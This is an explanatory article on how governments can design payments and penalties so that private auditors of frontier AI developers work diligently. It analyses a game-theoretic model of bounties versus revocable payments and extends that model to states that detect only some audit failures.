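# How government oversight capacity affects incentive-based auditing of AI developers

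## What is an incentive-based audit scheme, and where does the state come in?

In an audit of an AI developer, an outside body checks whether the developer's systems and practices meet a stated standard. In an incentive-based audit scheme, the government leaves this checking to private firms and non-profits rather than its own staff, and uses payments, licences and penalties to give those auditors a reason to be thorough. California, Connecticut and Illinois all passed laws on private AI auditors in 2026, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). In the United States, a private body that government has approved to assess AI developers is usually called an "independent verification organization", or IVO.

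An incentive-based audit scheme has three parties: the developer, which builds the AI and is audited; the auditor, which examines the developer and reports; and the state, which makes the rules for both and must judge whether the auditor did its job. Most current proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by computing power and revenue, which are easy to measure. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to use capability, and count a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

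### What an auditor examines

Auditors read safety policies, incident records and the minutes of release decisions, and they interview staff to check whether the company follows its own procedures. They also test how the model behaves. An auditor with "black-box" access sends the model inputs and studies the outputs, much as a customer could, but often with the safety filters switched off to see what the model would do if they failed. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internals and of training and testing records. "White-box" access gives the auditor access to everything, including the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model.

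Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should look at the whole company: its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. An accurate audit of one product can miss dangers elsewhere in the company. A developer might guard its public chatbot well but store the weights carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without safeguards. Or staff might internally use a riskier model than the well-controlled public one.

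The same paper describes four levels of assurance and gives rough prices, which rise with thoroughness and carry "very high uncertainty". An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and the auditor takes much of what the company says at face value. At the next level, for $1 million or more, auditors spend months on the audit and rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. The top two levels are meant to catch deception, would cost several million dollars a year, and were not yet feasible in January 2026, when the paper was written.

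Auditors differ in their detection rate, the chance that they find unsafe conduct when it is there. A miss occurs when an auditor passes an unsafe developer. Misses are awkward to punish because they need not involve dishonesty or even sloppiness. A competent team with three weeks and black-box access will overlook things that a longer audit would find.

Many so-called AI audits fall short of this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a literature review of audits of whole AI systems, required a real audit to have an independent auditor, a fixed standard, and an evaluation of the whole system. Most of the audits it covered had no external, independent auditor, and over 66% were only concepts or proposals.

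### From standard to penalty

The state has five linked tasks in the scheme. It sets a standard, requires developers to undergo an audit against it, approves the auditors, finds out whether their reports are true, and rewards or punishes the auditors accordingly.

Without a standard, an auditor can only hold a developer to its own promises, and the developer is free to promise very little. This is close to the current situation. Brundage and colleagues find no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier audits, and note that existing rules generally require companies to have a safety policy without specifying much about what it must achieve.

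If a standard exists but audits are voluntary, careful developers pay for audits and careless ones avoid them. The auditor can also work only as long as the developer allows. Kalkar and colleagues collect reports of developers restricting what evaluators could see and giving them very little time.

Approval keeps unqualified firms out, and the state can later withdraw it. Deciding which firms to approve is hard because the field is so young. According to Kalkar and colleagues, neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. Brundage and colleagues estimate the dedicated workforce at a few hundred people.

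Then the state has to learn whether the reports are true. The discovery rate, written *q*, is the chance that the state later finds out about a miss and acts on it. Suppose auditors with a detection rate of 60% examine 100 unsafe developers. They catch 60 and miss 40. If *q* is 25%, the state discovers 10 of the misses, and 30 unsafe developers keep their clean reports. In general, the share of unsafe developers that both checks miss is (1 − detection rate) × (1 − *q*). If *q* is close to zero, the state also cannot tell an auditor who worked hard from one who did no work, so there is little point in paying for the hard work.

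Finally, the scheme has to reward or penalise the auditor. The two main designs are a bounty scheme, which pays auditors for each unsafe developer they catch, and a revocable payment scheme, which pays all auditors but withdraws the payment from any auditor the state finds to have missed unsafe conduct. The state can also revoke an auditor's licence, but only if it can do without that auditor. If only one firm is competent to test for biological weapons risks, the firm knows that revoking its licence would leave nobody to do the tests.

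### Why a market alone falls short

There are several reasons to doubt that developers would simply hire good auditors and that bad auditors would go out of business.

The most basic reason for state involvement is cost. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which private regulators, acting as auditors, choose between high and low quality. High quality means buying better tools and hiring better people. In the model's baseline, a low-quality regulator makes a profit of 0 and has no chance of catching unsafe companies, while a high-quality regulator has a real chance of catching them but makes a loss of 1. AI companies see which kind of regulator they face and then decide whether to develop safely. If the high-quality detection rate is high enough, companies that would have cut corners stop doing so. Everyone else benefits, but the regulator bears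 the loss, so it chooses low quality unless the state helps.

A flat payment does not fix this. If the government pays every regulator an amount *g* per company, low quality earns *g* and high quality earns *g* − 1, so low quality earns 1 more whatever *g* is. To change the regulator's choice, the payment has to depend on something that the state can observe and that differs between good and bad regulators. The figures 0 and −1 are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for real AI auditors, but the argument holds as long as thorough work costs more than it brings in.

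Frontier developers now mostly choose and pay their own evaluators, and an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one credit rating agency could go to another. A rule that fees must not depend on the verdict is sensible but weak, because the auditor may still suspect that the next contract depends on it. The problem is worse because there are few frontier developers, so an auditor relies heavily on each client. In other fields, independence rules often treat a client as a concern once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that specialist auditors of frontier AI could stay under such a limit.

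Auditors with better access still have a conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over what such evaluators may publish began almost immediately. They propose requiring developers to pay into a common fund and having a separate administrator choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues list similar options, including payment by insurers, but think there is too little evidence to recommend one. A common fund would address the auditor's incentive to please the client but not the incentive to save effort, because an auditor on a fixed fee still keeps more of it by doing less work.

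Outsiders could correct this if they could tell good audits from bad ones, but they mostly can't. The evidence is confidential and technical, and a careless auditor's report can read much like a careful auditor's.

Market pressure can lead companies to seek outside checks on their products. For example, companies pay Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify consumer products when buyers avoid goods that lack certification. Developers who want to sell to hospitals, banks or government agencies may come to face the same pressure, and insurers could add to it. But some frontier developers put little weight on such customers, and people who never bought the product would bear much of the harm from a serious accident. Customer demand probably gets some developers audited, but it is a poor guarantee that the riskiest ones will be audited well.

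### Regulatory markets

The best-known attempt to combine private auditors with public control is the "regulatory market". *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, who would compete for their business. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance, listed OpenAI among several affiliations on the paper, so both had ties to a company that their proposal would regulate.

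Their main reason was an imbalance of money and talent between government and industry. The US National Science Foundation, which estimated that it supplied 83% of the funding for computer science research, spent about $6 billion in total in 2017. Google's parent company alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development that year. Public agencies attract few engineers, and overseeing AI will almost certainly require new AI tools. A market would let people make a living by inventing these tools, and would draw experts away from AI companies to work on them. It would also let one private regulator hold licences in many countries, each with its own requirements.

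The later version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), presents the proposal as an answer to two problems. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI (the technical deficit), while industry has the knowledge but no democratic authority to decide which risks the public should run (the democratic deficit). The government would therefore set the outcomes, and private regulators would work out how to achieve them. For example, a government might ask for high confidence that a frontier model cannot help terrorists make biological weapons, and let licensed firms decide how to test for that. These regulators could also have powers that ordinary auditors lack, such as imposing fines. IVOs are a milder form of the same idea. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* (Hadfield and Freedman) proposes that IVOs design and run the tests, while government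 defines the outcomes and keeps the power to grant and withdraw licences.

Private regulators in this model compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on quality, because each must show that it achieves the outcomes the government sets in order to keep its licence. If the state cannot tell whether a regulator achieves them, the cheapest regulator may be the one that checks least. Hadfield and Clark suggest ways to tell, such as randomly sampling a bank's transactions to look for money laundering, or tracking accident rates for self-driving cars. These methods work because banks and cars produce many events to count. Catastrophes caused by frontier models would be rare, and a government could not wait for enough of them to judge a regulator's performance.

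Hadfield and Clark also hope to make the state's job smaller by having it supervise perhaps 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This would help much less at the frontier, where there are few companies. They accept that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. They also acknowledge that regulation is "only as good as the capacity and willingness of governments to regulate".

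### Oversight capacity

Oversight capacity means the staff, expertise, access, legal powers and money a state has for checking auditors and acting on what it finds. The number of staff limits how many audits the state can review. Expertise lets them judge whether an auditor's tests could have found a problem. They need access to the auditor's working papers and sometimes to the developer's systems, and legal powers to demand that access and to fine or remove an auditor. All of this requires continuing funding. Hadfield and Clark blame badly underfunded oversight by the US aviation regulator for part of what went wrong before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

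Having plenty of one of these does not make up for lacking another. Fifty excellent engineers with no right to see anything beyond the final report will discover few misses. Willingness is separate, because a well-equipped agency may still hold back if its government fears losing a technological race. Since *q* counts only the misses the state acts on, unwillingness and incapacity both lower it.

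A body outside government could do the checking. Brundage and colleagues want one like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Kalkar and colleagues agree that the overseer could be non-governmental, which might free it from public-sector salary caps and political swings. But they insist that it should not carry out its own evaluations, to avoid a conflict of interest.

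Checking an auditor means assessing whether its work was sound and its report true, rather than whether the developer's systems and practices are safe. Kalkar and colleagues propose quality reviews of some audits picked at random, some with high stakes, and some that have drawn credible complaints. A reviewer can use the auditor's file to spot a skipped test or an unsupported conclusion, but the file is much less useful for finding a danger the auditor never looked for.

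Checking whether an auditor's report was true takes a back-check, in which the state or someone it appoints repeats all or part of the auditor's work. A back-check needs much the same skills and access to the developer as the original audit, though only for a sample of cases. This is a problem because difficulty in hiring and keeping people with those skills is one of the main reasons for turning to private auditors. Hadfield and Clark concede that their model may ease the government's recruitment problem but will not eliminate it.

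## Which rewards make auditors diligent, if the state can check them?

Suppose the state always finds out when an auditor has passed an unsafe developer. Bova and colleagues argue that paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch would then do almost nothing for the quality of AI auditing, and that revocable payments would work much better. A reader can check most of their model by hand.

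### How the model works

The players are auditors and AI developers. A government outside the game sets the rewards and makes every developer use an auditor. The auditor moves first, choosing either high-quality audits, which catch 60% of unsafe developers, or low-quality audits, which catch none. Developers see this choice and then follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a high-quality auditor.

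The baseline has 50 auditors and 50 developers, and the profit gap between low-quality and high-quality auditors is 1 per developer. The government has *g* = 1.2 per developer to spend on auditors, which is slightly more than the gap. The units are arbitrary, so only the size of the payment relative to the gap matters.

Developers compete in pairs to be first with a major AI breakthrough. This part of the model builds on the race in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The breakthrough is worth *B* and takes *W* rounds of safe work, and *B*/*W* is 100 in the baseline. Working safely reduces a developer's payoff by 1 per round. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast, but with probability *p_r* it has a disaster and loses everything it gained. An unsafe developer caught by the auditor must slow down to half the speed of a safe developer, and then has a one-in-three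 chance of beating a safe rival.

### The dilemma zone

Suppose cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and brings a 60% risk of disaster. Two safe developers each have an even chance of winning the prize, so each gets an average of 50 per round, or 49 after the cost of safety. If one cuts corners, it wins for certain and sooner, which makes the prize worth 150 per round. It avoids disaster only 40% of the time, so it gets 60 on average. The table gives a developer's average payoff per round for every combination.

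| Developer's choice | Low-quality auditor, rival safe | Low-quality auditor, rival unsafe | High-quality auditor, rival safe | High-quality auditor, rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 49 | −1 | 49 | 39 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 30 | 44 | 25 |

Under a low-quality auditor, cutting corners gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore cut corners and get 30 each, when they could have had 49 each by being safe. Bova and colleagues call the range of such cases the "dilemma zone", where society prefers developers to be safe but they choose not to be. In the baseline, society is taken to prefer whatever gives the developers the highest total payoff.

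A high-quality auditor changes the developers' choice. The 60% chance of detection cuts a developer's payoff from racing against a safe rival to 44, less than the 49 from staying safe. Staying safe is also better against an unsafe rival, with a payoff of 39 rather than 25.

The same payoffs determine the edges of the zone. The cost of safety is small compared with the prize, so we can leave it out and measure payoffs in units of *B*/*W*. With no detection, two safe developers get 1/2 each, and two unsafe ones get (1 − *p_r*) × *s*/2 each. Safety is therefore better for the pair when *p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

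When the risk is high, "everyone safe" and "everyone unsafe" can both be stable. Developers who learn by copying one another then tend to settle on the choice that does better against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets 1/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets (1 − *p_r*) × *s* against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. The total for safety is higher when *p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), and this threshold is the upper edge.

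So the dilemma zone runs from 1 − 1/*s* to 1 − 1/(3*s*), or from about 0.33 to 0.78 when *s* is 1.5. Han and colleagues give the same bounds. Below the zone, disasters are rare enough that the developers do better by racing. Above it, the risk is enough to make them act safely without an auditor.

The published paper by Bova and colleagues has both inequalities the wrong way round. It uses *p* for the chance of avoiding disaster but has society preferring safety when *p* > 1/*s*, which would mean when disaster is unlikely. The printed payoffs also lack a factor of *s* in the cell for an unsafe developer facing a safe one, which would lower the upper edge at *s* = 1.5 from 0.78 to about 0.71. The table above includes the missing factor. Neither error affects the argument about auditors.

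### Why bounties fail

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, starting from the last move. In the dilemma zone, developers will be safe under a high-quality auditor and unsafe under a low-quality one. The auditor knows this and compares what it would earn in each case.

Bova and colleagues give the auditor's earnings per developer as follows, with baseline values filled in. Before any reward, profits are *r_h* = −1 for high quality and *r_l* = 0 for low quality. The detection rates are *p_h* = 0.6 and *p_l* = 0.

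| Developers' strategy | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Revocable payment, high quality | Revocable payment, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | *r_h* = −1 | *r_l* = 0 | *r_h* + *g* = 0.2 | *r_l* + *g* = 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | *r_h* + *g p_h* = −0.28 | *r_l* + *g p_l* = 0 | *r_h* + *g p_h*² = −0.57 | *r_l* + *g p_l*² = 0 |
| Safe only under high quality | *r_h* = −1 | *r_l* + *g p_l* = 0 | *r_h* + *g* = 0.2 | *r_l* + *g p_l*² = 0 |

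The squares are probably there because developers race in pairs, and an auditor keeps its payment only if it catches both.

A flat payment would leave the gap of 1 in place, so auditors would stay low quality.

With a bounty, the last row of the table gives −1 for high quality and 0 for low quality. A high-quality auditor never collects the bounty, because its developers know it would probably catch them and so they behave safely. A low-quality auditor collects nothing either, but it doesn't pay for good tools and staff. If low-quality auditors occasionally caught an unsafe developer, bounties would favor low quality even more, because only low-quality auditors would have anyone to catch.

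The baseline puts bounties at a slight disadvantage because it sets them too low to motivate any auditor. Even if every developer were unsafe, a 60% chance of 1.2 would be worth only 0.72, less than the extra cost of 1. The bounty would have to exceed about 1.67 to be worth pursuing. Raising it further would not solve the problem, though. A large bounty might lead to good auditing in a market full of unsafe developers, but only until those developers became safe.

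*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion about inspectors in general. In its model, an inspector can choose any level of effort, and its employer sees only how many offenders it catches. Suppose there are 100 potential offenders, and the number who offend falls steadily as the chance of detection rises. At a 20% chance, 80 people offend and the inspector catches 16. At an 80% chance, 20 people offend and the inspector also catches 16. The employer cannot tell these cases apart and has to pay the same for both, so the inspector picks the one that takes less effort. The number caught peaks at 25, when the chance of detection is 50%. No payment based on the number caught can get the inspector to raise the chance of detection above 50%, even if the employer has unlimited money.

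This result is more general than the one for AI auditors but milder, because here a bounty produces some monitoring. Bounties fail completely in the model of Bova and colleagues because their high-quality auditor deters all developers from unsafe behavior. If one developer in three stayed unsafe even under a high-quality auditor, a bounty of 5 would just cover the extra cost of good auditing (1/3 × 0.6 × 5 = 1). Real deterrence is surely incomplete, so bounties would probably help somewhat, though less as auditing improved.

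Bounties could also backfire with the people most likely to take up AI auditing. Buechel and Muehlheusser consider inspectors who care strongly about preventing offences. These inspectors already work hard enough to deter most offenders, so they would catch more people by deterring fewer. A larger bounty therefore makes them work less. This is a real concern because many AI evaluators are non-profits that presumably care about safety for its own sake.

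The argument against bounties also depends on developers knowing how good their auditor is. If they have to choose without knowing, the two sides are playing what economists call an inspection game, in which neither can predict what the other will do. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, explains that each side's incentives then affect only the other side's behaviour. Heavier punishments lead to fewer inspections and leave the number of offences unchanged. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which discusses AI auditing alongside these games, calls this the "paradox of penalties".

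In an inspection game, larger bounties reduce the share of developers who are unsafe. Auditors will pay for quality only if enough developers are unsafe to make it worthwhile, so with the numbers above the unsafe share settles at 1/(0.6 × bounty). This is a third with a bounty of 5 and a sixth with a bounty of 10. But Andreozzi (2004) showed in *Rewarding policemen increases crime* that stronger incentives for inspectors lead to more offences if the inspector moves first.

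Real AI audits probably fall in between. A developer can see how many people the auditor sends and what they ask for, but may have made its important safety decisions months earlier. Bounties would work better if developers could not predict how thorough the next audit would be.

### Why bug bounties are different

Bug bounties look like a counterexample. Many technology companies pay outside researchers who report security flaws in their products, and OpenAI announced such a programme in 2023. Bova and colleagues accept that these programmes work, citing evidence that they keep revealing flaws for about the cost of a few extra software engineers.

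They reply that companies offer these bounties themselves because they want to know about the flaws. A company generally faces no punishment when someone finds a flaw, and mainly loses the time it takes to fix it. Better researchers also tend to earn more, whereas in the model better auditors earn less unless the state steps in. They predict that the problem would return if a regulator punished companies directly for what bug hunters found.

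This seems right, but bug bounties may survive for a simpler reason. Most software flaws are mistakes, and a company cannot choose to stop making them when a skilled researcher is looking. Bugs therefore keep appearing, whereas deliberate corner-cutting might stop.

Some AI dangers are like software bugs in that the developer may not know about them. For example, it may not know that its model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. An auditor cannot deter a developer from creating a danger it is unaware of. Bounties could be a good way to find such dangers, even if they are a poor way to reward checks on whether the developer is cutting corners. They would not replace audits, since bug hunters do not set out to show that a company complies with a standard and may miss problems in a system's basic design.

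A bounty can take forms other than money. Bova and colleagues warn against reputation systems that rate auditors by how much unsafe conduct they expose. If a high rating brings an auditor future work, it acts as a bounty.

### Why a revocable payment works

A revocable payment rewards the auditor for deterrence, because the auditor keeps it when there are no unsafe developers to catch. If developers are safe only under a high-quality auditor, such an auditor misses nothing and keeps the payment of 1.2, which leaves it 0.2 after its loss of 1. A low-quality auditor misses its unsafe developers, has to return the payment, and ends up with 0, so high quality is now the better choice.

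In general, high quality is better when *r_h* + *g* > *r_l* + *g p_l*², which rearranges to

*g* > (*r_l* − *r_h*) / (1 − *p_l*²).

With the baseline values, the payment must exceed 1, the profit gap. It must be larger if low-quality auditors sometimes catch unsafe developers, because those auditors then sometimes keep the money. If they catch 30%, the payment must exceed 1.10, and if they catch 50%, it must exceed 1.33. A payment of 1.2 is enough if they catch fewer than about 41%.

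The detection rate of a high-quality auditor does not appear in this formula, but it has to be high enough to make developers stay safe. In the example with a 60% risk of disaster and *s* = 1.5, the minimum is about 42%, based on the developers' payoffs. If the best auditors caught only 30% of unsafe developers, a developer with a safe rival would get 52 by cutting corners and 49 by staying safe, so it would keep cutting corners. Even good auditors would then miss most unsafe developers and lose their payments, so they would do better to save their money.

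Harsher penalties for developers lower this minimum. If the state shut out every developer that an auditor caught, a detection rate of about 25% would be enough in the same example. Bova and colleagues doubt that governments could do this to powerful companies, so they assume the milder penalty of slowing a developer to half speed. They point to Microsoft, which lost antitrust cases and still operates in the same markets.

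### What the simulations add

Backward induction assumes that everyone thinks ahead perfectly. Bova and colleagues also used evolutionary game theory to study what happens if auditors and developers learn from experience. Occasionally, an auditor compares its results with another auditor's, or a developer with another developer's. The better the other's results, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. Very rarely, an auditor or developer tries a new strategy at random.

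Because experiments are so rare, a new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The market therefore spends nearly all its time in states where all auditors make the same choice and all developers follow the same strategy. There are six such states, since auditors have two choices and developers have three strategies. Bova and colleagues calculate how likely the market is to move between these states, and use this to find the share of time it spends in each over the long run.

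With bounties, the market gets stuck with low-quality auditors and unsafe developers, as backward induction predicts. The market does much better with revocable payments, but not as well as backward induction predicts, because it cycles between good and poor auditing.

The cycle starts with high-quality auditors. Developers that are always safe then behave exactly like those that are safe only under high-quality auditors, so the market can drift by chance from the second strategy to the first. Once all developers are always safe, a low-quality auditor earns 1.2 and a high-quality one earns 0.2, so auditors stop making the effort. Developers then find that they earn more by cutting corners. Once they are always unsafe, a high-quality auditor would lose 0.57 while a low-quality one breaks even, so poor auditing persists. It ends only when developers drift back to being safe under high-quality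 auditors, which makes good auditing profitable again.

So even if the state discovered every miss, there would still be periods of poor auditing, because auditors would correctly notice that diligence was unnecessary for the moment. Real auditors who expected developers to relapse might keep up their standards, but an auditing firm short of money might not.

A larger payment makes good auditing more common, but it also leads to what Bova and colleagues call overregulation, where auditors slow down developers that society would rather leave alone. If the payment is high enough, high-quality auditing is worthwhile for auditors even when developers stay unsafe and some go uncaught. It then spreads to cases below the dilemma zone, where everyone would do better by racing. Under the printed payoffs, this takes a payment above about 2.8 (1 ÷ 0.36). Bova and colleagues report it at a payment of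 2, so their simulations may have used 0.6 instead of its square, 0.36. They favour a payment only slightly above the profit gap and accept that some developers will stay unsafe.

The concern about overregulation depends on how much society would lose in a disaster. Bova and colleagues give an example in which language models carry a 50% risk and cutting corners makes developers four times as fast. At that speed, the dilemma zone runs from a risk of 75% to about 92%, so the example falls well below it and audits would mostly get in the way. But this baseline includes only the developers' losses. When the researchers add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of getting new AI early, auditing improves welfare in a much wider range of cases. Harm to outsiders is the main reason to audit frontier developers, so the version that includes it is the better guide, and it supports larger payments.

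Bova and colleagues ran several other tests of their baseline:

- **Fewer developers.** With about 10 AI companies instead of 50, revocable payments still help but less. Behaviour becomes noisier, with more high-quality auditing where the risks are low and less in the dilemma zone. Cutting the number of auditors to about 10 makes no difference.
- **Mixed rewards.** If 20% of the reward is a bounty and the rest is revocable, the scheme collapses. A 10% bounty only weakens it a little.
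- **Profit gap.** If high-quality auditing costs no more than low-quality auditing, it becomes the norm. If the gap is larger than the payment, the scheme fails.
- **Better low-quality auditors.** If low-quality auditors also catch some unsafe developers, the same payment achieves less.
- **Slower learning.** If auditors and developers are slower to copy success, their behaviour is less predictable and auditing helps less.

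The result for fewer developers is troubling, because the frontier has far fewer than 50. It probably also understates the problem, because the number of companies in the model affects only how they learn. In a real market, a handful of developers would also find it easier to collude.

The collapse with mixed rewards occurs because bounties reduce the revocable payment below the profit gap of 1. If 20% of a budget of 1.2 goes to bounties, the revocable part is only 0.96, whereas a 10% share leaves 1.08, which is enough to cover the gap. The tipping point is therefore a bounty share of about 17%. A government with a larger budget could afford a larger share, since a 20% bounty from a budget of 2 would still leave a revocable payment of 1.6. So this test gives no reason to think that a small bounty is harmful in itself, only that money spent on it is mostly wasted.

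### How realistic are the assumptions?

The profit gap is the easiest assumption to defend, because thorough audits cost more. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that outside evaluators may develop tests that are too easy if AI companies are more willing to work with those who do. Bova and colleagues concede that the gap could be small if developers valued a prestigious auditor or users demanded a reliable one. They also note that if good auditing were extremely expensive, governments might be able to recognise good auditors before they did any work, and would not need such indirect rewards.

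The detection rate of 60% is much less well supported, because nobody measured it. Bova and colleagues chose it because, in their model, it comes closest to making developers safe in only the cases where society wants them to be. With the missing factor of *s* restored, the best match at *s* = 1.5 is nearer 65%. Bova and colleagues expect real auditors to do worse than 60%, which matters a lot if the minimum for deterrence is around 42%.

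A fixed rate is also a simplification. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled how well tests detect that an AI system has crossed a threshold of danger. In this second model, the chance of detection is

1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*),

where *r*(*u*) is how sensitive the tests are at danger level *u*, and the integral runs from the threshold to the system's true level. When a system has only just crossed the threshold, the integral is close to zero, and so is the chance of detection. It reaches 60% when the integral reaches about 0.92. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, halving their sensitivity means that the system must go twice as far past the threshold before auditors have a 60% chance of noticing.

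This second model deals with dangerous capabilities rather than careless conduct, so its detection rate measures something slightly different. But it suggests that an auditor's detection rate falls whenever AI advances faster than the tests. An auditor good enough to deter developers last year may not be good enough this year, and a state that kept paying it the same amount would get less deterrence for its money.

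The model does not include false alarms. An auditor who fails every developer never misses an unsafe one, so a revocable payment on its own rewards excessive caution. Similarly, Bova and colleagues warn that auditors might invent or exaggerate problems to collect bounties. Developers who choose their own auditors would avoid those with a reputation for false alarms, but letting them choose also pushes auditors towards leniency.

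Economists have long argued about the same choice in policing. In 1974, Gary Becker and George Stigler thought it better to reward enforcers for success than to penalise them for weak enforcement, the opposite of what Bova and colleagues recommend for auditors. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) builds on their paper but takes wrongful arrests into account, and favours a balance between rewards and penalties. Stronger penalties for wrongful arrest lead to fewer mistakes but more crime, while weak ones lead to careless investigations, which also reduce deterrence. This suggests that the state should check some of the developers that AI auditors fail as well as those they pass.

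Good auditors might also refuse to take part. In the baseline they earn 0.2 per developer when all goes well, and lose 0.57 if developers turn out to be unsafe whatever the auditor does. Few firms would accept work in which they could lose their income for an honest failure to find a problem. This issue doesn't arise in the model because it assumes that auditors have no better alternative. In practice, competent AI evaluators could work for AI companies instead, so the payment would have to be well above the profit gap.

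The most important assumption is that the state always learns when an auditor misses an unsafe developer. In the table of auditors' earnings, an auditor that does so always loses its payment. The discovery rate *q* is therefore 100%, although Bova and colleagues do not give it a symbol or vary it. They say that the government must monitor AI incidents and be able to check on AI companies independently, which is demanding because elsewhere in the model the government cannot tell a good auditor from a bad one.

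The two are not strictly contradictory, because it can be easier to notice an accident than to judge the quality of an audit. But waiting for accidents would not reveal every miss. Even if the risk of disaster were 60%, 40% of unsafe developers would avoid one, and their auditors would keep the money. Real disasters are presumably much rarer, so many more misses would go undetected.

People outside government might also discover which auditors are diligent. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds journalists and other commentators to a game between developers, regulators and users. The commentators can investigate developers and regulators thoroughly or save themselves the effort, so they too need a reason to do good work. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), users decide whether to trust AI based on its regulators' reputation, and regulators gain when users adopt it. This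 could reward diligence without a government payment, but the reputations are public from the start, so somebody must already have found out which regulators were good.

The state may not need to see everything the auditor sees. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) works out when a contract can motivate a monitor whose observations are private and take effort to make. The revocable payment, by contrast, works only if the state finds misses. If the state found none, a low-quality auditor would keep its 1.2 every time.

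## What happens to these rewards when the state's checks are weak?

The calculations below drop the assumption that the state discovers every miss. They are this reference's own extension of the model by Bova and colleagues and do not appear in the paper.

### How much a weak state would have to pay

Suppose the state discovers a miss, and takes back the payment, with probability *q*. A high-quality auditor whose developers behave safely has missed nothing and still earns *r_h* + *g*. A low-quality auditor loses the payment only if it misses something and the state finds out, so on average it earns *r_l* + *g*(1 − *q*(1 − *p_l*²)). High quality is the better choice when

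*g* > (*r_l* − *r_h*) / (*q*(1 − *p_l*²)).

This is the old condition divided by *q*. If the profit gap is 1 and low-quality auditors catch nobody, the payment must exceed 1 when the state discovers every miss, 2 when it discovers half, and 10 when it discovers one in ten. The published payment of 1.2 stops working once *q* drops below about 0.83. At *q* = 0 no payment is large enough, because the scheme is then equivalent to the ineffective flat payment.

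In this model, developers race in pairs, and *q* is the chance that the state discovers an auditor passed an unsafe pair. If the state had a separate chance of discovering each of the two misses, a chance of about 59% per developer would be enough at a payment of 1.2.

The published simulations also apply to weaker states, because the effect of a revocable payment on auditors' choices depends only on *g* × *q*, the payment multiplied by the share of misses the state discovers. A payment of 1.2 from a state that discovers half of all misses therefore has the same effect as a payment of 0.6 from a state that discovers them all. Bova and colleagues found that expected welfare jumps once the payment passes 1, so with imperfect discovery the jump comes when *g* × *q* passes 1. A state slightly below that point spends money on the payments but gains almost no welfare from them.

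If the state's checks were moderately weak, with *q* at 80%, auditors would stop making an effort and developers would cut corners, but the state would notice because it would keep discovering misses. If *q* were 5%, the state would discover only about 5 misses for every 100 unsafe developers that auditors passed, which would look much like a market with good auditors and few unsafe developers.

Suppose thorough work costs $500,000 more than cursory work, roughly the gap between the two lowest audit levels in Brundage and colleagues' price estimates. A state that discovered half of all misses would then have to put more than $1 million at risk per developer, and a state that discovered a tenth would need more than $5 million.

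Most of that money would be profit for good auditors. A high-quality auditor paid 10 has 9 left after its loss of 1. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) addresses a similar problem among law enforcers who might take bribes. One of its two methods is to monitor enforcers and pay them enough to make honesty worth more than a bribe. If an enforcer can keep a bribe of *b*, and the state catches bribe-takers with probability *p* and dismisses them, the extra pay has to exceed *b*/*p*. The condition for auditors has the same form. Such wages are expensive, but Becker and Stigler would recoup the cost by charging enforcers an entrance fee. An AI auditor expecting a profit of 9 per developer should likewise be willing to pay nearly that much for a licence, if it could raise the money.

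The threshold of 0.83 is also awkward because the best auditors in the model catch 60% of unsafe developers. A state that paid only 1.2 would have to be at least as good at finding unsafe conduct as the specialists it was paying, and a state that good could inspect developers itself. Bova and colleagues simulated a government that inspects companies directly and catches 60% of the unsafe ones. Unlike the private auditors, it deterred all unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone. Bova and colleagues still prefer private auditors, because the government kept inspecting where the risks were low and slowed down developers for little benefit, but they describe the two approaches as complements.

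The state may discover things that a more skilled auditor missed at the time, because it can wait for accidents, listen to whistleblowers and rerun old tests with better tools. But the longer this takes, the weaker the auditor's incentive. An auditor that values money 20% less for each year it has to wait would treat the loss of a payment in five years as about a third of the same loss today, which weakens the incentive as much as cutting *q* by two-thirds.

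### When good auditors lose the payment by mistake

The state can also misjudge a good auditor. An AI system might cause an accident that no reasonable auditor could have predicted, and an agency under public pressure might blame the auditor anyway. Or reviewers might judge an old audit by tests that did not exist at the time.

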